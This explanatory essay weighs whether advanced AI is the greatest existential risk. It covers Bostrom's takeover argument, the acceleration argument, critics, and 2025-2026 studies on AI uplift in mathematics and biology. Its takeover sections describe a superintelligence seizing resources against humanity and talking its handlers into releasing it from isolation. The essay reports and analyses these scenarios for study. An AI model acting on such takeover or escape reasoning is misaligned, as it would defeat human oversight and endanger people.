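# Is advanced AI the greatest threat, or one speculative technology among many?

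## Existential risk, superintelligence and technologies that do not yet exist

Philosophers and scientists have named several technologies as possible causes of human extinction, including nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, machines that would build things atom by atom, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They disagree about how AI ranks among these threats. Some, including Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote some of the founding papers on the subject at Oxford University, argue that AI could be the greatest threat, partly because a capable enough AI would do research so fast that the other dangers would arrive sooner. Critics reply that nobody has built such an AI, so it gives no firmer ground for alarm than an unbuilt nanoweapon and deserves no special rank. We call this the parity objection.

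The quarrel is hard to follow without fixing a few terms first, "greatest" above all.

### What makes a risk existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the idea and sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. It reserved the word "existential" for dangers that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This excludes a global recession, because people recover from it, and genocide, which is terminal for its victims but local.

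Bostrom's leading historical example of an existential risk was all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it, or that the survivors would ever rebuild. He did not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which might destroy the cities hit but would not end humanity's prospects. He also excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom called such events extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them.

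Greaves (2023) surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and gives cases that a definition limited to extinction would miss. A war or pandemic might leave a few survivors at subsistence level who never regain an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Extinction is also bound to happen eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so what people fear is extinction that comes too early.

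The word "permanently" raises a separate problem. Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to take over the world and looks unshakeable. Greaves points out that if an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the value of the future, nobody living under the regime could be certain that one had happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on the loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. On that definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe as soon as it destroys most of the future's expected value.

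If an AI killed every human, "Earth-originating intelligent life" might, on a strict reading, still survive, because the AI would itself be intelligent and have come from Earth. Bostrom still classifies this case as extinction. Greaves allows that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. The plainer definition, which refers to "human extinction", counts every such case as existential and leaves open how bad it would be.

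### Superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition covers any hardware, whether one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. An example would be a single system that far outdid the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at strategy and the best diplomats at persuasion.

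Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify as a superintelligence. It was good only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. For example, Bostrom notes that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

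The concept closest to superintelligence is artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) places it between narrow AI, which performs a single function, and superintelligence, which surpasses people in virtually all domains. The paper also says that a superintelligence can potentially set its own goals. Bostrom's definition does not include this. A definition should not settle in advance whether a very capable machine would pursue goals its makers never wanted, since that is one of the points in dispute.

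The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's name for AI in general. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which is taken from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. This would include a program that suggests films. Giella notes that in the technology industry "superintelligence" still typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, which is much closer to Bostrom's sense.

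Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that would build objects atom by atom and might copy itself. Its central device, an assembler, would use a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy to build a wide range of solid structures with every atom in place. The version people fear is a robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on dirt or other organic matter and makes more of itself. Bostrom warned that a malicious person could release such robots to eat up or poison the biosphere, and he thought they looked considerably easier to develop than a defence against them.

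Many real products are labelled "nano" but are nowhere near this. Some sunscreens, for example, contain mineral particles less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across, but the particles don't build anything. Bacteria come closer, since they copy themselves and many live on organic matter, but they can't build a jet engine from a blueprint.

Superintelligence and the assembler are speculative technologies because nobody has built them, and people rely on reasoning to judge whether they are feasible or what they would do. The hydrogen bomb does not quite qualify because it exists and engineers have tested it, although nobody has seen an all-out nuclear war and the effects of such a war on the climate remain uncertain. Engineered viruses are partly speculative. The "doomsday virus" that Bostrom described, slow to cause symptoms and highly lethal, was imaginary, but he could point to a similar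 real one. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a form of mousepox with 100% mortality, which also killed half of the vaccinated mice.

The word "speculative" describes the kind of evidence behind a technology, so a person can call a technology speculative and still think it is almost certain to arrive.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom discusses both molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines, neither of which exists yet. He writes that nanotechnology "might" allow weapons far more destructive than thermonuclear bombs or biological weapons. Superintelligent machines "might be built", and their actions could determine whether humanity has a future. Those who raise the parity objection question why AI should top the list of threats if the same sort of reasoning puts both technologies on it.

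### Probability without a track record

Some dangers have occurred often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is roughly a one in 5,000 chance per century. Superintelligence and self-copying robots have no such record because nobody has built either yet, so any probability given for them has to be subjective, meaning a degree of belief based on the available evidence.

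For example, once a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, heads is in one sense either certain or impossible. A person who has not looked should still give heads a probability of one half and bet accordingly, because they have to choose without knowing how the coin landed.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to existential risk. In his view, a risk exists if people have some reason, given what they know at the time, to assign a bad outcome some probability, even if they later discover that the outcome was impossible. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere, something now known to be physically impossible. Bostrom argued that decisions have to rest on risk in this subjective sense because people have nothing else to go on when they choose.

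This helps people who worry about AI up to a point, because a critic cannot dismiss the danger merely by saying that superintelligence may turn out to be impossible. But it also applies to many other dangers. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct also includes particle accelerator accidents and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. Since a danger can easily qualify for such a list, comparing them depends on how much probability each one deserves.

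There is also no obvious way to check the numbers. In other fields, a betting market can make a subjective estimate concrete, but Bostrom noted that it would be foolish to bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. A figure alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One person might say "one in a hundred" after counting impact craters, and another might say the same after an evening's argument.

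### Greatest in what sense?

"The greatest threat" may mean the danger most likely to cause extinction. In 2002, Bostrom ranked sudden-extinction scenarios by likelihood, as a rough basis for discussion. He placed deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

"Greatest threat" may also mean the danger with the most expected deaths. That number is the sum of each possible outcome's death toll multiplied by its probability. A danger that could never cause human extinction can still rank first by this measure if it happens often enough.

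"Greatest threat" may also mean the danger most worth working on, which depends on what effort would achieve. Bostrom held that a risk is more serious, other things equal, if human action can make it significantly more or less probable. His 2002 list also includes destruction by a hostile alien civilisation, but he left that to future generations because nobody can do anything about it now. The effect of further work also depends on existing funding. Bostrom reckoned that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on existential risk, while the same sum spent on world peace would be "like a drop in the ocean".

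The table below uses three made-up dangers and made-up figures, for one century and a world of 8 billion people.

| Danger | Chance of extinction | Chance and toll of a lesser disaster | Expected deaths | Share of the danger that $1 billion removes | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1% | none | 80 million | 0.1% | 80,000 |
| Recurrent | 0.1% | 50% chance of 300 million deaths | 158 million | 0.1% | 158,000 |
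| Preventable | 0.2% | 1% chance of 1 billion deaths | 26 million | 10% | 2.6 million |

Each of the three dangers in the table can correctly be called the greatest threat, depending on the measure. The all-or-nothing danger is the most likely to end humanity. The recurrent danger has almost twice as many expected deaths as the all-or-nothing danger, because an even chance of losing 300 million people adds 150 million to the 8 million from its small chance of extinction. The preventable danger has the fewest expected deaths, but it is the one on which a donor with a billion dollars should spend the money.

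The ranking by deaths also depends on whether future people are counted. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, and each of those lives weighs as much as a present death, the totals become about 10 billion for the all-or-nothing danger, 2 billion for the preventable one and 1.2 billion for the recurrent one. This is the same order as the chances of extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether to count future lives this way. Greaves explains that extinction naturally comes out as enormously bad for those who judge the world by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. A permanent world tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, but it might kill rather few people, so it would barely count in a ranking by extinction or by deaths.

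### Acceleration and takeover

There are two different arguments for ranking AI as the greatest threat. The acceleration argument is that AI hastens or worsens other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. It draws on Bostrom's claim that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people can now foresee. On this argument, even a perfectly obedient AI with no goals of its own could be the greatest threat if people misused its discoveries or lost control of them.

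The takeover argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would itself disempower or kill humanity. This would require a machine powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it, with a goal that takes no account of people. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which starts turning the Earth into paperclip factories. The argument does not depend on malice or on a robot war like those in films. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war. If a terrorist asks an AI for a lethal virus and gets one, that is an example of the acceleration argument, whereas an AI that makes the same virus unasked, to clear people out of the way of its factories, is an example of takeover.

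## The argument that AI is the greatest threat because it speeds up other dangers

In 2003, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would be radically different from earlier inventions, each of which had given people one more useful tool. A superintelligence would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so it would speed up progress in every other field. Bostrom gave eight examples of what it might soon produce, most of which sound beneficial, such as an end to ageing and disease, space travel, and the revival of people frozen at death. The only military example is "advanced weaponry, probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", which presumably means that an attacker could destroy another country's nuclear forces without suffering retaliation.

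Bostrom hardly mentions acceleration when he discusses the risks of superintelligence. The dangers he describes all come from the machine's goals. Its builders might make it serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might get its goals wrong and end up with the paperclip factories. More subtly, the machine might create a world that people today would think they wanted but that lacks something essential to a good human life. He even treats speed as a reason to build superintelligence soon, before nanotechnology arrives. So the 2003 paper contains the opening claim of the acceleration argument, but it argues for the danger of AI on the grounds of takeover.

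### The takeover argument in outline

Bostrom developed the case for takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, rests it on three claims:

- A superintelligence would have the means to bring everything on Earth under its control, including people.
- Its intelligence would not determine its final goals, so a brilliant machine could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
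- Whatever its final goals, it would probably try to get as many physical resources as possible, because resources help with almost any goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.

People need the same land, energy and materials that a machine would use, so a machine that took no account of people would probably take what they need to survive.

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to get its power partly from better planning and partly from the technology it invented. But it might not need inventions to get started. He suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might still persuade its handlers to release it.

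### Danger without a rogue machine

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, thinks people pay too much attention to AI takeover. In a 2025 talk, he assumed that superintelligence already exists and argued that the fundamental danger is the power it confers, whether on people or machines. He thinks the focus on rogue machines has done harm, because it leads people who find them implausible to dismiss the whole danger and draws those who take them seriously into alignment research. That research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, which, he argues, makes powerful AI easier to sell and so brings the dangerous capabilities closer.

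Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity or killing more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one yet, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms in which every molecule is the mirror image of the normal one. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several who had worked towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Another candidate is a nuclear bomb simple enough to build at home. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed such a design existed, although a builder would still need the uranium or plutonium.

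Some people would use a recipe for ruin if they had one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted the apocalypse and later tried to start it, and their attacks with sarin nerve gas and other weapons killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

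One reader of the talk objected that a superintelligence could foresee which inventions are dangerous and refuse to develop them, if its makers gave it that principle. Nielsen answered that one system with this principle does not help much once many groups can build their own, because some will leave the principle out. The same reader pointed out that AI could also kill everyone without any special invention, if people had let it run enough ordinary robots and infrastructure.

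Nielsen accepts that his worry is about scientific ingenuity in general, with AI as a "supercharger" that might quickly uncover recipes people would otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. He had already written in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) that science and technology as a whole seemed to be the fundamental threat. He would probably leave the problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

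In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress, at the pace of the last hundred years, into a decade. The dangers they expect include engineered pathogens, much larger nuclear arsenals and molecular nanotechnology. They also describe insect-sized armed drones, and calculate that one for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They list AI takeover as one challenge among many.

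Some of these inventions could make war more likely as well as more destructive. If a country developed a missile defence that worked, it could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. A rival that expected this might attack before the defence was ready.

### From faster research to the greatest threat

Put together, these claims suggest the following argument:

1. Advanced AI would greatly speed up research in nearly every field.
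2. Some of the resulting inventions would be very dangerous.
3. Defences and institutions would not speed up by as much.
4. No other technology speeds up research in general.
5. Therefore, AI is the greatest threat.

The argument fails without the claim about defences and institutions. Suppose that science will eventually produce ten dangerous inventions, and that each has an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6%. This chance is the same whether the inventions arrive over a century or within a decade.

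The total risk rises if rushing makes each invention more dangerous. Laboratories might cut corners on safety, for example, or governments might still be arguing about one invention when the next arrives. If this raised the risk from each invention to 3%, the total would be about 26%. These figures are made up, but they show how much the argument depends on whether defences and institutions can keep up.

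Faster research could matter in two other ways. First, Nielsen suggests that AI might find things nobody would otherwise have found. With twenty inventions at a 1% risk each instead of ten, the total risk rises to about 18%. Second, faster research could increase the risk to people alive today. If one of the ten inventions arrives each decade, someone with fifty years left to live faces five of them, for a total risk of about 4.9%. If all ten arrive in the next decade, the same person faces a 9.6% risk.

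MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such rapid progress to make a global catastrophe considerably more likely in any given year, and to keep the danger high for a long time. The yearly risk could rise even if the total risk stayed the same, since ten inventions in a decade carry about ten times as much risk per year as ten in a century. They argue that fast progress would create distinctive problems because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, but they say they are not claiming it would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

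### Whether defences would fall behind

Much of their case for this is a thought experiment in which the events of the last century happen ten times faster, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

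If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, the same events would happen sooner. But people cannot think ten times faster, and many political institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers could help a good deal, but people would still need time to understand the advice and act on it.

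Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who criticise the idea of superintelligence, provide some further support. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. But in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they note that attackers do not have to wait for this slow process. A hospital might need months to choose a new security tool, test it and train its staff, while a criminal with the same AI could start using it that afternoon.

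Kapoor and Narayanan think the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their main example is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These became mainly tools for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Even so, the transition to the internet was rough, and for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

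Their preferred remedy is resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery wherever an attack comes from. Yet they call the US government's record on this "underwhelming" and say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. These are good reasons to expect defences to lag, at least for a while. They think ordinary policy could fix the problem, whereas Nielsen doubts that institutions can adapt quickly enough once AI begins to reveal recipes for ruin.

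### Whether AI would speed up research enough

The argument that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers could do the same thinking, grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and the systems become about ten times more efficient. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI's share is tiny, but once AI does as much research as humans do, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's pace.

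Their model allows for diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as people use up the easy ones, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the rate of progress. Even so, they calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or slightly less than a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have reached the limits of the power supply and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade.

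Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against sudden change concerns the delay between a discovery and its widespread use. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to be slow. It is less reassuring about weapons, because a single laboratory could make a deadly virus without businesses having to adopt it.

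Their point about experiments challenges the argument more directly. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed only a few hours of practice to master chess. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of science to be like driving, because new knowledge often depends on trials with people or organisations, and societies will not allow such trials to increase rapidly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that an AI could not remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI.

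MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields would not hold back the fast ones. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. With so much thinking available, researchers could also design much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, they assume that research effort would have to grow ten times more than their simple model implies, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

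This reply works for progress on average, but the acceleration argument depends on progress in dangerous fields. A decade could bring enormous advances in mathematics and theoretical economics but little change in biology or engineering, and so produce hardly any new weapons. On the other hand, some limits on experiments exist because people are careful. A drug company has to run slow trials to show that a medicine is safe, but someone designing a biological weapon doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, so the analysis doesn't cover the one weapon on Bostrom's list.

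### Self-improving machines

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges a stronger claim about speed, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than humans. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) describes a model from Bostrom's 2014 book in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad points out that growth of this kind often slows down. World population growth slowed after a well-known 1960 paper projected that the population would become infinite in 2026.

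He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown in AI. One is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the progress in computer chips from a given amount of research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. Engineers also cannot keep shrinking chip parts that are already close to the size of atoms.

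Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. That limit is a serious problem for a theory that predicts near-infinite growth. But if the same fractions applied to research, a century of progress could still happen in a decade, which is all MacAskill and Moorhouse claim. If half of research time went into experiments that nobody could speed up, a century of progress would take at least fifty years. The acceleration argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the work in each dangerous field consists of slow experiments.

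Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance, on tasks from chess to predicting protein structures. But steady gains can make a system useful enough to transform a field. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people have used AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. They say that doing this by experiment might have taken millions of years of researchers' time.

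Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to criticism like his, also treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but defends the more modest claim that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

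Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks at the mathematics of self-improvement. He starts with a formula from Bostrom's book:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself, so its intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise as the system becomes more intelligent, because it will have already made the easy improvements.

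For example, suppose a system with intelligence I has optimisation power I + 1. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the system gains 5.5 units a year when its intelligence is 10 and 50.5 when it is 100. If recalcitrance is instead I + 2, the gains at the same two levels are about 0.92 and 0.99 units a year. The yearly gain approaches one unit but never exceeds it, so there is no explosion.

Benthall thinks recalcitrance would rise in practice because there are limits to how much a system can improve its predictions. It can calculate more accurately and faster, but only until its calculations are perfect and run as fast as its hardware allows. It cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions without evidence, and it has to interact with the world to get new evidence. He concludes that a machine could not become vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own code, though he concedes that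 this is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

But AI systems do not have to improve on their own, because companies give them more hardware and data. The conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes this kind of outside help and no runaway self-improvement. Thorstad's and Benthall's objections therefore weaken a takeover argument that relies on a sudden leap in intelligence more than they weaken the acceleration argument, because steady growth in AI could still produce a very large research workforce.

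### Whether AI is unique

Electricity, computers and the internet have also helped researchers in many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another general-purpose technology. They argue that technology has always been the source of human power, and that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. On this view, AI may greatly speed up research without being unique.

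The best answer is that AI could replace researchers as well as help them. Computers made each scientist more productive, but the number of capable scientists still limited how fast research could go. If AI can do the scientists' thinking, companies could add researchers by running more copies of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also objects that a technology can be quite unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

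Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are right, AI would be easier to control and a takeover would be less likely. Their view matters much less to the argument that AI speeds up other dangers, because a new virus designed by a human and an AI together would be just as dangerous as one designed by an AI alone.

AI might still have rivals among technologies that do not yet exist. Molecular nanotechnology could make many kinds of weapon, although someone would have to design them first. A closer rival is enhancing human intelligence through genetic engineering or devices connected to the brain. Some people propose this as a defence against superintelligence, but Nielsen thinks it would probably bring recipes for ruin closer too, because it doesn't matter whether the intelligence that finds them runs on silicon or on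 brain cells. If he is right, AI is not the only technology that could speed up research in general. People who call AI the greatest threat for this reason would have to argue that it will probably arrive sooner than the alternatives or have a larger effect.

Even then, it would not quite follow that AI is the greatest threat. In the example with ten inventions, haste raises the total risk from 9.6% to about 26%, so AI adds about 17 percentage points. If nuclear war carried a 20% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period, and AI did not affect that risk, nuclear war would be the greater threat.

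## Whether AI already makes other dangers worse

The acceleration argument assumes that advanced AI would greatly speed up research in nearly every field, and that defences would not speed up by as much. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on both premises. The AI systems tested are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but researchers can already measure how much they help a physicist, a beginner in a biology laboratory or someone looking for flaws in software.

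### Calculation and proof

AI has made its most spectacular progress in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that have carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents (AI models that can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming language) found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

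Agents have also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open with the same probability. Above a certain critical probability, water can travel infinitely far through the open pipes. The conjecture was that it cannot do so at exactly the critical probability.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions both proofs but studies more ordinary work. The researchers asked specialists in theoretical physics for unpublished problems and collected 50, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One is to find the size of the disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate. Another is a variation on a published calculation, and took a co-author of the original paper about a day to solve. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents without hints and marked only the final answers, which were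 nearly all numbers that nobody could guess.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five agents solved 21. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes in them, and Astra was right each time. Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, so it had apparently memorised much of the physics literature.

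These scores come from a single run of each agent. Some of the specialists had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few answers might have leaked. Solving the problems also involves applying known techniques to new cases and does not require great originality.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation of this kind comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something a person can calculate. In their experience, agents dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. The researchers could not measure this, and they say others may have had different experiences. But it might explain why agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, even though they calculate as well as the best humans.

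A day of an expert's work for less than $3 is an enormous saving, but Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too. If calculation took up a third of a physicist's time, an agent that did it instantly would make the physicist only 1.5 times as productive.

### Why laboratories are slower

A computer can check a calculation quickly, so an AI agent can try many approaches in a day. In biology, a person or a robot has to mix the ingredients and wait for the result.

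OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an attempt to shorten the wait. OpenAI connected GPT-5, an older model, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 planned a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. In six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of making it by 40% compared with the best earlier method.

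No human team could have tested so many mixtures by hand in that time. Even so, once GPT-5 had web access and the relevant papers, it needed three rounds and two months to beat the old record. The result covers a single protein, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. In an earlier experiment, reported in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made one standard method for working with DNA 79 times more efficient, but that method is one step in a much longer process.

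Protein design shows how much still depends on testing. Many medicines are proteins that stick to a specific target in the body, and biologists normally use specialised AI models to design new ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, the company's general-purpose models can do this by reasoning and writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets, and that specialised models then filled in the chemical sequences and chose which designs to test. It says that 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) stuck to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

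RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a success rate of 19% in the paper that introduced it, though that was a separate experiment, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They made 182 versions of six small antibodies by rewriting their binding parts, and 70% of the versions stuck to their targets.

Anthropic had published a similar test in August. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reported that Claude had succeeded with 14 of 15 targets. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10.9% because it counts targets rather than designs. Anthropic tested 1,320 designs, an average of 88 per target, and a target can count as a success even if most of its designs fail.

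General-purpose AI can now do work that recently needed specialised tools, but about nine in ten of OpenAI's new protein designs failed, and it took laboratory tests to find out which ones. Sticking to a target is also an early step, and a protein that does so may still be useless as a medicine or for causing harm.

The delay may shrink as robots take over more of the work. *Risky Business*, a survey of the field by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, suggests that laboratories that customers control over the internet could allow fully automated research within a decade. It also warns that these laboratories remove the need for years of hands-on training, one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

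### Measuring uplift in biology

Textbooks already contain a great deal of information about viruses, so the relevant measure for a language model is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. To measure it, researchers usually give one group the internet and a language model, give a similar group the internet alone, and compare how many in each group succeed at a task.

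Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, success becomes five times as likely. The ratio is the same if the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, but almost everybody still fails. Uplift also depends on who is using the AI, because a beginner may not know what to ask.

Testing a model on its own is much cheaper than testing people who use it. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the June 2026 model scored higher than any earlier model on three of four expert knowledge tests. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), agents matched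 or beat experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. One older model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA.

AI companies used to cite such tests as evidence of safety because their models did worse than experts. A member of the team behind the main laboratory trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that the companies can no longer do this. But a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with that model.

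### Beginners at the computer and at the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a science background worked through written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

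In the study, beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone (range of uncertainty 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that also had expert results, beginners with AI did better than experts without it. The models often did better still on their own, so users apparently lowered the models' performance.

The samples were small, especially the group of ten. Some participants had experience writing instructions for AI models, and everyone knew whether they were using AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. A few also found some of the questions posted online. Still, a fourfold difference is too large for these problems alone to explain.

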